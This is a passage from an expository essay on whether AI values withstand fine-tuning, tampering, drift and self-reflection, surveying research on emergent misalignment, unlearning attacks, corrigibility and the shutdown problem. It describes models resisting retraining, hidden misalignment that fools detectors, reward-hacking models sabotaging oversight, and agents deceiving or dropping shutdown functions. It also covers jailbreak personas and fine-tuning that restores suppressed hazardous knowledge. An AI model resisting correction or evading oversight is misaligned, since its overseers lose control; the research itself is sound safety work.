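Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Their proposed explanation resembles the persona view of jailbreaks. The bad characters a model learned in pretraining would give bad answers, so fine-tuning on such answers makes the model more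 likely to act like those characters in other ways too.

The same feature was strongly active on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. This suggests that an input attack and a change to the weights can share a mechanism, but the evidence covers only some jailbreaks.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misconduct in up to 62% of answers. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on invented questions and answers with the same content did. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to require training on examples of bad answers, not just on text about bad people.

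A faulty grader can also reinforce bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong advice, the model also became broadly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. So, at least in these experiments, a failure under optimization pressure can lead to a change of values.

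It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and severity rose with model size. Models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early mostly avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, among Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuning on insecure code causes the effect only in versions specialised for programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same rate of misconduct may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

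### Corrections that seem to work

Early results suggested that developers could repair a misaligned model with further fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of good code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but the model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than after training on good code.

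In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the models also seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Length may not explain the recovery in Wang and colleagues' repair, but anyone repeating it should check.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

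They found the same pattern with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the model was also told to format its answers as a piece of Python code, 25% were misaligned. They then tried to correct a model trained only on insecure code by training it on 10,000 examples of good conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but with the Python instruction the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%.

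That is still a low rate, and the correction did most of what a developer would want. But a developer who tested the model without any of the relevant cues could have concluded that the problem was solved. As with the coin in CoinRun, training and testing have to separate things that usually go together. Here the developer may not know which cues matter, because a few bad examples can go unnoticed in a huge training set.

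Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to the training data that excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn a bad character. One such instruction described the model as malicious and evil. The resulting models mostly behaved well when later prompted without an instruction, but harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, could bring the misconduct back. The problem was smaller when models were trained on their own answers or on written-out reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring because companies' reinforcement learning tends to have both features.

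### Whether tampering predicts input attacks

If attacks on weights and attacks on inputs exploit the same weaknesses, developers could use the success of one to estimate the success of the other. The best test of this is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each. They added one version released by another group, for a total of 65 models, and tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

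The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would get about 25% right. The last column shows the quality of the model's longer answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
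| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting held up very well against adversarial inputs but very badly against tampering. Fine-tuning usually restored most of the knowledge within 16 steps, and sometimes a single step restored a lot. So few steps could hardly have taught the model the subject from scratch, which means the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning left a model that had trouble writing fluently.

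Che and colleagues measured how well 11 attacks worked on 65 models and found that three *principal components*, each a weighted combination of the attacks, explained 89% of the variation in success. If the attacks were unrelated, explaining that much would take many more components. This suggests that the attacks work through related mechanisms. But all 65 models were derived from one original, and nearly all come from eight training runs, which probably makes the attacks look more closely related than they would across unrelated models.

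Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or deleting unimportant weights, tended to work best on the same models that input attacks worked best on, so it could help predict which models would resist those attacks. Fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of how well input attacks could work. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well, on 60 of the 65, as a separate input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team.

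Some of this follows from logic. An attacker who may fine-tune may also choose not to, so the true worst case over weights and inputs together is at least as bad as the worst case over inputs alone:

$$\max_{D,\,k,\,x} L\big(M(D,k),x\big)\;\ge\;\max_x L(M,x).$$

If a model withstands every combination of fine-tuning and prompts, it withstands every prompt. The reverse doesn't follow, as representation rerouting shows. The inequality holds for true worst cases, but the experiment compared the best attacks people had found, so there could be exceptions.

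The researchers ran a similar experiment on nine existing models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks. They found no clear evidence that the results of tampering correlated reliably with those of their main input attacks, and they attributed this to having only nine models. The results of tampering did correlate well with those of an additional, proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation.

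The main experiment tested suppressed knowledge, not values. Knowledge that fine-tuning uncovers in a few steps was already in the model, so a clever prompt might uncover it too. Misconduct that appears after fine-tuning may have been created by the training. GPT-4o did not praise Nazis before it was trained on insecure code, and the fact that it did so afterward is weak evidence that a prompt could have made the original model do the same. To test whether vulnerability to fine-tuning predicts vulnerability to prompts in the case of values, researchers would need to measure misconduct that no one requested, under both kinds of attack, in many models with different aims. Even for knowledge, success on one set of biology questions did not strongly predict success on another.

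### Drift over many changes

A developer may change a model hundreds of times, and each change might go slightly wrong. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (November 2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed but unreliable tests. These modifications include changes to the system's long-term memory as well as its weights.

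One argument that alignment is fragile starts from an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is in a very specific state, and random motion takes it out of that state. An aligned system is also in a specific state, so random changes should tend to ruin it. Developers can counteract this by testing and correcting systems, as a burner can keep the pot warm. But each test eventually stops working, because developers correct the systems that fail it, and these may drift again, while systems whose misalignment the test misses go uncorrected.

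The authors then raise a strong objection to their own argument. To survive the tests, a system has to be misaligned and hide it, and that is a very specific state too. Drift from alignment to hidden misalignment needs some asymmetry between them. They suggest a *counting argument*, which requires three things to be true:

- Far more settings of the weights give hidden misalignment than give alignment.
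- Training can move between the two without passing through settings that perform badly.
- After long training, a model tends to end up in the larger region wherever it started.

As far as they knew, nobody had tested any of these. The second is doubtful if the features that reveal misalignment also help the model do its work, because hiding them would then reduce performance.

One of their toy models simulates 10,000 agents. Each agent has its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step and is either detectable or not. Detectable misaligned agents are replaced by aligned ones whose traits come from the current population. Agents that drift quickly and detectably soon disappear, so drift slows, and the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell by 5 percentage points in the first 10 steps, for instance, it would fall by about 10 in 100 steps and 20 in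 10,000. The share fell much faster when the population started with fewer slow-drifting agents. The simulation is informative only about the speed of the decline, because the rules guarantee its eventual direction: undetectable misaligned agents never leave or change back.

The other toy model follows training by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps. It has a true level of alignment *a* and a bias *b* in the detector, both of which training can change. Leaving out noise, the detector reports

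$$\min(1,\;a+b).$$

If the AI's alignment *a* is 0.5 and the detector's bias *b* is 0.5, the detector reports perfect alignment. Training rewards a high report, so each time the detector detects a problem, training raises *b* as well as *a*. Occasional small pushes toward misalignment then build up undetected. Alignment no longer falls to zero when a biased detector also lowers the AI's performance. The model includes random pushes away from alignment and none toward it, which comes close to assuming that alignment will decline.

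Finally, they fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and tested them with e-mails in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, and they could not explain why. This is weak evidence either way. They tried only one round of fine-tuning, not a long series of modifications, and the example answers may have helped to preserve good conduct because they came from GPT-4, a safety-trained model.

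Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably either false or not a problem in practice. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained for harmlessness or honesty, mostly reasons benignly. Their evidence for drift includes the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but one reader observed that breaking a model's fine-tuning should mostly return it to the behaviour of its base model, which may be bad and incoherent without being the hidden pursuit of a goal. The same reader added that if reinforcement learning rewards finishing tasks at any cost, the resulting behaviour isn't drift, because it is what the training selects for.

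Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motives at first could develop widespread dangerous ones while in use, and calls this the most plausible near-term route to consistently adversarial misalignment. Clymer and colleagues' experiment does not rule this out, because they tested models after training and not over months of use.

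### Whose changes values should resist

A developer's correction and an attacker's tampering both use training examples to adjust a model's weights, and nothing in a training step identifies who ordered it. Resistance built into the weights will therefore tend to hinder both. Whether this resistance is worth having depends on how likely the model's values are to be right.

Let *g* be the chance that they are. If they are right, resistance prevents a harmful change, which would otherwise happen with probability *a* and cost *H*. If they are wrong, it prevents a correction, which would otherwise happen with probability *c* and save *S*. Resistance does more good than harm only if

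$$g\,a\,H\;>\;(1-g)\,c\,S .$$

For a model that a company hosts and guards, *a* might be 5% and *c* 80%. If *H* and *S* are equal, the developer would have to be more than 94% sure of the model's values before making them hard to change. Few developers could honestly claim that today. For a model with public weights, *a* is close to 1, because somebody is bound to try, and *c* is close to 0, because the developer can't correct copies others have downloaded. So resistance is worth having at almost any level of confidence in the model's values.

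This suggests that a developer could harden the version it releases against fine-tuning and keep an ordinary copy for further work. For a hosted model, it can put the protection in the training service, as with the limit on the first five tokens, and lift it when it needs to make a correction. The model's resistance then depends on who controls access, not on the weights. Either approach fails if a thief or rogue employee gets the developer's access, and the developer's own changes may be the ones to fear. Both also assume that the model won't try to influence its training, which may be false for a system that can reason about its own retraining.

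## Robustness to reflection

A system that can reason about its own retraining can also reason about its own values and may decide to change them. Its values or decision rules are *reflectively stable* if it would keep them after examining them, even when it could change them.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a definition precise enough for proofs. It treats an agent as a series of moments when it makes a decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties *tiles*, or repeats over time like tiles on a floor, if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to those properties. Trust depends on which modifications are available. An agent may find nothing to change if it can adjust only how cautious it is, but may find a lot to change if it has access to all of its code.

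A decision rule can be unstable even if the agent's values never change. Suppose an agent wants only money, and a being that predicts people perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the being asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that acts on what it knows at the time will refuse to pay on heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the flip, however, the expected gain is $45 for an agent that would pay and zero for one that would refuse. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite its decision rule before the flip.

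### Unchanged, endorsed and good

Values can stay the same without the agent endorsing them, and an agent can endorse values that are bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions a woman who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and wishes she did not have it. If she can't get rid of the desire, it persists without her endorsement. An AI that wants only to make paperclips might still have and endorse this aim after examining it for a thousand years, but that would not make the aim any better.

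Good values can also be unstable. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who became an egoist by reading it would endorse the change afterwards. So a proof that an AI's values were reflectively stable would show only that they would last. Whether that is good depends on the values, as it does with resistance to fine-tuning.

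### Why an agent would keep its goals

The main argument for expecting stable goals is that an agent has to judge a proposed change by the goals it has now. For example, an agent whose only goal is to plant trees would judge a switch to the goal of cleaning rivers by its effect on tree planting. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to agents that maximize expected utility, the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes.

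| Option | Trees planted | Kilometres of river cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the new goal | 50 | 800 |

Switching is much better by the new goal, but the agent judges by its present goal, and by that goal switching would mean 950 fewer trees, so it refuses. It refuses even if it learns that its programmers always meant it to clean rivers, because switching would still mean fewer trees. It may also have a reason to deceive them if they try to correct it.

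The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agent compares options by their consequences. An agent that acts from habit may never make the comparison.
- Its goal covers what happens after the change. An agent that cares only about trees planted in the next hour has no reason to mind what it will want tomorrow.
- Its goal doesn't concern which goals it should have. An agent that wants to do whatever its programmers want would switch if they asked.
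- The change brings no other benefits. If a donor offers to plant 2,000 trees in return for the switch, the agent should accept, since 2,050 trees are better than 1,000.
- The agent predicts the effects of the change correctly.

The last assumption can easily fail. In an online discussion of goal drift, one participant imagined an AI trained to make money. The AI decides it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, so it makes itself enjoy it and ends up working constantly for no pay. An agent may therefore lose its goal even if it wants to keep it.

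### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals must also be able to tell whether a modified version of itself, or a new agent it builds, will pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) that this is hard for an agent that relies on proof.

Suppose a parent agent takes only actions it has proved safe, and wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The parent can't check each of the child's actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the child would be no cleverer than the parent. It has to reason more generally that the child will act only on proofs of safety, that anything the system proves is true, and that the child's actions will therefore be safe.

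The problem is the middle step, that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of ordinary strength can accept this about itself. Let *p* be any statement, such as "this action is safe", and suppose the system accepts that if it can prove *p*, then *p* is true. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *p*". The system can then reason as follows.

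1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can prove "if *L* is provable, then *p*", since that is just *L*.
2. The system can also prove that *L* is provable, because it can check the proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of *p*.
3. The system accepts that *p* is true if it is provable. So if *L* is provable, *p* is true.
4. But that conclusion is *L* itself, so the system has now proved *L*.
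5. *L* is therefore provable, and by step 3, *p* is true.

These steps work for any *p*, so if the parent trusts its own system in general, it can "prove" that a disastrous action is safe.

A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker system of proof, but each generation is then weaker than the last, and the chain must end after finitely many steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this. In one, the system contains an unknown number *k*. If the child proves an action safe for *k* steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1 steps, as long as *k* is positive. People outside the system know that *k* can be arbitrarily large, so the chain can be arbitrarily long. But it is unclear what a real agent would take *k* to mean. Another solution works only for agents that believe a standard foundation of mathematics is inconsistent.

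The obstacle concerns agents that insist on proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues used this to sketch positive results. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Such an agent pays the $10 on heads, so the coin game gives it no reason to rewrite its rule.

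In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how its code works. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two policies are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

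This proof is short because its agent has already planned a response to every possible observation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it picks red whenever *q* is below one third. It then picks red both times and gets half of what it could have had, which gives it a reason to change its decision rule. To prove stability for this agent, Demski and colleagues first assume that such cases don't occur. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and go on to look for weaker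 ones.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether errors accumulate. One participant in a discussion of the obstacle thought that a mind relying on ordinary human reasoning could not safely make a billion changes to itself, because it could never be sure enough of each one. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's values, a billion changes will corrupt them about 1,000 times on average. For a 99% chance of no corruption, the risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion, and formal proof is the obvious way to reach that level of certainty. But this calculation assumes that nobody, including the agent, ever repairs a corrupted value.

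### Values that conflict or are vague

The tree-planting agent could judge a change by its one clear goal, but Carlsmith points out that humans have no such goal. A person's beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together, and one can't look up the person's real values to check whether a change preserves them.

Many philosophers think that what is valuable for a person is what an idealized version of them would value, for instance one who was fully informed and had resolved all inconsistencies. Carlsmith has been drawn to this view but doubts that it gives a unique answer. Suppose someone believes that they must save a drowning child even if it ruins an expensive suit, that they may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. Reflection will resolve the inconsistency by making them give up at least one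 of these beliefs, but different people, or one person in different moods, may give up different ones.

The problem gets worse as the idealization becomes more extreme. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world contains vast, unconscious patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and it says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It seems that nothing independent of Carlsmith's values could settle whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong, and that his present values are too messy to settle it either. Letting the idealized self decide which kinds of reflection are legitimate would be circular.

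For an agent like this, the claim "these values would survive reflection" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of reflection, including what information the agent gets, in what order, and which changes count as learning and which as manipulation. Turner's claim that reflective agents avoid plans that would fool their own values doesn't remove this difficulty, because the altruist deciding whether to read the novel doesn't know whether it would fool them or teach them something.

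Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes one way reflection might change an AI's values. The agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and *conservatism*, which means keeping the values one already has.

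As an invented example of this trade-off, suppose an agent's ten separate values account for all of its 100 firmest judgments, and one broad principle accounts for 80. The agent counts one point against a system for each judgment it contradicts and *λ* points for each separate value it contains, and prefers the system with the lower total. The ten values get 10*λ* points and the principle gets *λ* + 20, so the agent adopts the principle if *λ* is above about 2.2. Two agents with identical values that weigh simplicity slightly differently can therefore end up with very different aims, particularly in new situations, where the principle may recommend things that none of the ten values would.

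Ngo thinks that early advanced AI systems will probably have a mixture of values that people approve of and values that training rewarded by mistake. An AI that values both human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematize them into benevolence towards other agents. One that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might systematize them into gaining power over the world. Systematization could happen through training, or because the model reasons about what its values have in common. It might happen only after deployment, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

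One reader asked why an agent should resolve conflicts between its values at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. Ngo accepts that AI systems may systematize their values less than humans do. He is also sceptical of the most extreme outcome, an AI that cares only about some meaningless microscopic pattern, because that outcome would be alien and undesirable by the standards of its earlier values. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. If a broad or hidden aim rarely affects what a model does, training may remove it.

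### Whether corrigibility lasts

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown. It is a good test of these ideas because the argument for goal preservation implies that a goal-directed agent will reason its way out of being corrigible. Thornley's shutdown problem, a simplified version of the corrigibility problem, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues also want the agent to build only successors that obey the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a similar goal, a switch that an AI wants to keep even when it can modify itself.

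Soares and colleagues examined a way to make the agent indifferent to the button. Let *U*_N be its score for normal work and *U*_S its score for shutting down properly. After a first action *a*, the agent gets *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The term *f* compensates the agent exactly for being shut down, so the agent has no incentive to change the chance that the button is pressed. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down. But if the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown function saves a little effort, it has a reason to leave it out.

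| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation *f* | 100 | 1,101 |
| Total score if somebody presses | 100 | 101 |

The machines that ignore the button score one point higher whether or not anybody presses it. The compensation cancels the penalty of 1,000, and would also cancel a penalty of a billion. The agent's indifference protects the button from interference, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. The agent therefore won't accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its own shutdown function when it rewrites its code, or to give one to its successors.

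The method can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It will build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. When the button is pressed, the agent receives compensation equal to the score it expects when the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation is 10. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open.

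Paul Christiano replied in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to the agents he wants to build. Such an agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include the preference that it stay correctable. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to, so its designers don't need to balance its incentives. The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent's goal doesn't concern which goals it should have, and Christiano rejects that assumption for these agents. If the agent's present goal is to do what the overseer wants, it will accept the overseer's corrections when it judges them by that goal.

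Christiano also claims that an approximately corrigible agent becomes more corrigible. An agent with a slightly distorted picture of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want the distortion removed. The agent therefore helps remove it and tries to build successors with a more accurate picture. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

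A simple model shows what this would achieve. Let *e* be the size of the distortion, let each generation add a new distortion *n*, and let correction leave a fraction *r* of the old one, so that

$$e_{t+1}=r\,e_t+n .$$

With *n* = 2 and no correction (*r* = 1), the distortion reaches 100 after 50 generations. If each generation corrects half of what it inherits (*r* = 0.5), the distortion never exceeds 4, starting from zero. That would answer the worry about a billion self-modifications, since errors would no longer accumulate without limit. But *r* is fixed in the model, and some errors would raise it by making the agent less willing to accept correction. A change that looks small in the code can therefore have a large effect on the distortion.

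Christiano concedes much of this. He writes that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly ruin its corrigibility, and that developers need designs in which such changes are unlikely. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values is fragile, because a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries. Corrigibility learned in training can also fail in unfamiliar situations, like any other learned disposition.

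Yudkowsky also worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weaker than humans, then reconsider the principle of corrigibility once it is more intelligent and draw extreme conclusions from it. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it explicitly considers. This defence seems uncertain, because people can examine and revise their habits of reasoning as well as their principles, and an AI able to redesign itself presumably could too.

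Other critics doubt that training would produce the right disposition. A 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal accepts that almost-corrigible agents would help people correct them, but denies that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would automatically make it corrigible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which goal an agent ends up with. Both sides can accept that agents judge changes by their present goals. This leads an agent whose goal is planting trees to resist correction, but leads one whose goal is to be correctable to remain so.

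Formal work presented in January 2026 supports the idea that corrigibility can last if an agent has the right objectives. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. No amount of success at the task can outweigh any loss on a higher objective, so the agent can't trade away the button as it did in the machinery example. The theorems cover many steps and the agent's successors. If the agent learns its objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors.

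A commenter objected that an agent with strict priorities will in practice think only about the highest one, because under uncertainty there is nearly always something more it could do for it. The reply was that the safety objectives are tests of the next step, not long-term projects. For example, the agent passes the test of deference by waiting for approval, and can then continue its task. This answers the objection if developers can build an agent whose safety objectives concern only the next step. The commenter thought building such an agent was the hard part, and the theorems assume it has been done. The same work proves that no general procedure can verify whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will remain safe forever, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

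### Resisting retraining and surviving reflection

Some language models, when told that developers were going to retrain them, have acted to keep their existing preferences. This does not show that their values would survive reflection, because the models resisted a revision that somebody else chose, and reflective stability concerns revisions that the agent would choose. Similarly, a person may refuse to let their parents change their religion and then give it up after a year of private thought.

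Inferring reflective stability from resistance requires the premise that the model resisted because it had examined its values and would keep them. But the model may instead be imitating stories about AI systems that resist their makers, or a trained habit may make it defend whatever its instructions describe as its values. Even a model that reasons correctly about goal preservation may never have checked whether its values conflict. It could block the developer's changes and later systematize its values into something that neither it nor the developer would recognise.

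The reverse inference, from reflective stability to resistance, also needs a premise. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether or not the model agrees. An agent that completely endorses its values might still lose them in a few training steps, unless it can foresee the training, can influence it, and wants to. A corrigible agent might not want to, because the values it would never revise on its own could include letting its developers revise them. So a model's accepting retraining without protest is little evidence of what it would do to its own values if it had the chance.

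### What experiments have measured

Language models' values can be studied by experiment, but most experiments address only part of the question, such as whether a model has consistent preferences at all. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and others repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then tried to find a single scale of value that would predict the choices. Such a scale predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models also tended to prefer futures in which their values had not changed much.

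Consistent preferences make goal preservation more plausible, because they give the model something like a single standard for judging changes to its goals. They also leave fewer conflicts for reflection to resolve. But these preferences were measured through forced choices between short descriptions, and Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the values models express in surveys can change with how the questions are presented. A model can also have perfectly consistent preferences without ever having considered whether to keep them.

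Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen came closer to studying reflection in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025). They had models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum and decide who was to blame. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, the order strongly affected the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

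These results don't show that GPT-4.1 had the most stable values, since a model may stick to its verdict out of stubbornness, or change it because another model pointed out a fact it had missed, with its values unchanged. The effect of order is more informative. It suggests that the outcome of deliberation depends on the procedure as well as on the models' initial values, as Carlsmith's argument would lead one to expect. However, these models are now old, and they were responding to each other rather than examining themselves.

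Another line of research trains models on reflective text. *Context Awareness* (2026) tested whether this protects them from emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training on bad examples. The researchers used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that had been through *character training*. In this method, developers write a list of traits, train the model to show them in many situations, and then train it on text in which it reflects on its own character. They fine-tuned each version on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and asked it unrelated questions. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

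Without character training, 7.0% of answers scored 30 or less. All 11 trained characters had lower rates, the lowest being 4.4% for a humorous one. A character designed specifically to resist such training had a rate of 3.8%, but this is based on far fewer answers, so the difference from the humorous one may well be chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, most characters also helped, but a sarcastic one made the misconduct much worse.

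In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the harmful training data instead of the model's character. After each bad answer, they had the user ask whether the answer was appropriate and what the assistant would do differently. The model wrote the replies before it had any harmful training. This helped too, though less than character training.

Reflection may not have caused either improvement. Even the one character of the 11 that was designed to enjoy causing harm by subtle means seemed to protect the model. Several commenters suggested that extra fine-tuning on any text might make a model harder to change, and the researchers agreed to test characters with neutral traits. The scoring may also miss quiet misconduct, since the harmful character scored 98.1 out of 100 before its harmful fine-tuning.

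Even if reflective text helps, the experiment measures resistance to fine-tuning rather than robustness to reflection. The researchers chose the changes, and the model could not accept or refuse them. In the second experiment, the model learned to imitate reflections written by an earlier version of itself, which is different from examining its values and deciding whether to keep them.

In a more direct test, a model would identify conflicts among its values and propose revisions, and researchers would change its weights to implement them. They would then measure its conduct on tasks that don't mention values, and repeat the process until the model stopped proposing revisions. They would also need to run this process on many copies of the model, giving them different information in different orders. If the copies ended up with similar values, that would be evidence that those values are reflectively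 stable for a model of that ability. If they ended up with very different values, it would be unclear which copies, if any, had the values the original model would have kept on reflection.
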